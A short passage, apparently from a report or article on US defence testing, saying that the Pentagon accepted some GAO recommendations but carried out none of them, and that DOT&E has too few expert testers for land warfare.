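Continuous testing also needs more expert attention than a single test at the end. In December 2025 the Pentagon fully accepted 7 of GAO's 13 recommendations for modernising its testing, but according to the lawmakers' letter it had not carried out any of the 13 by August. DOT&E's annual report says testers of complex technology need deep and broad expertise, but in January 2026 the office had five civilian posts for all of land warfare.
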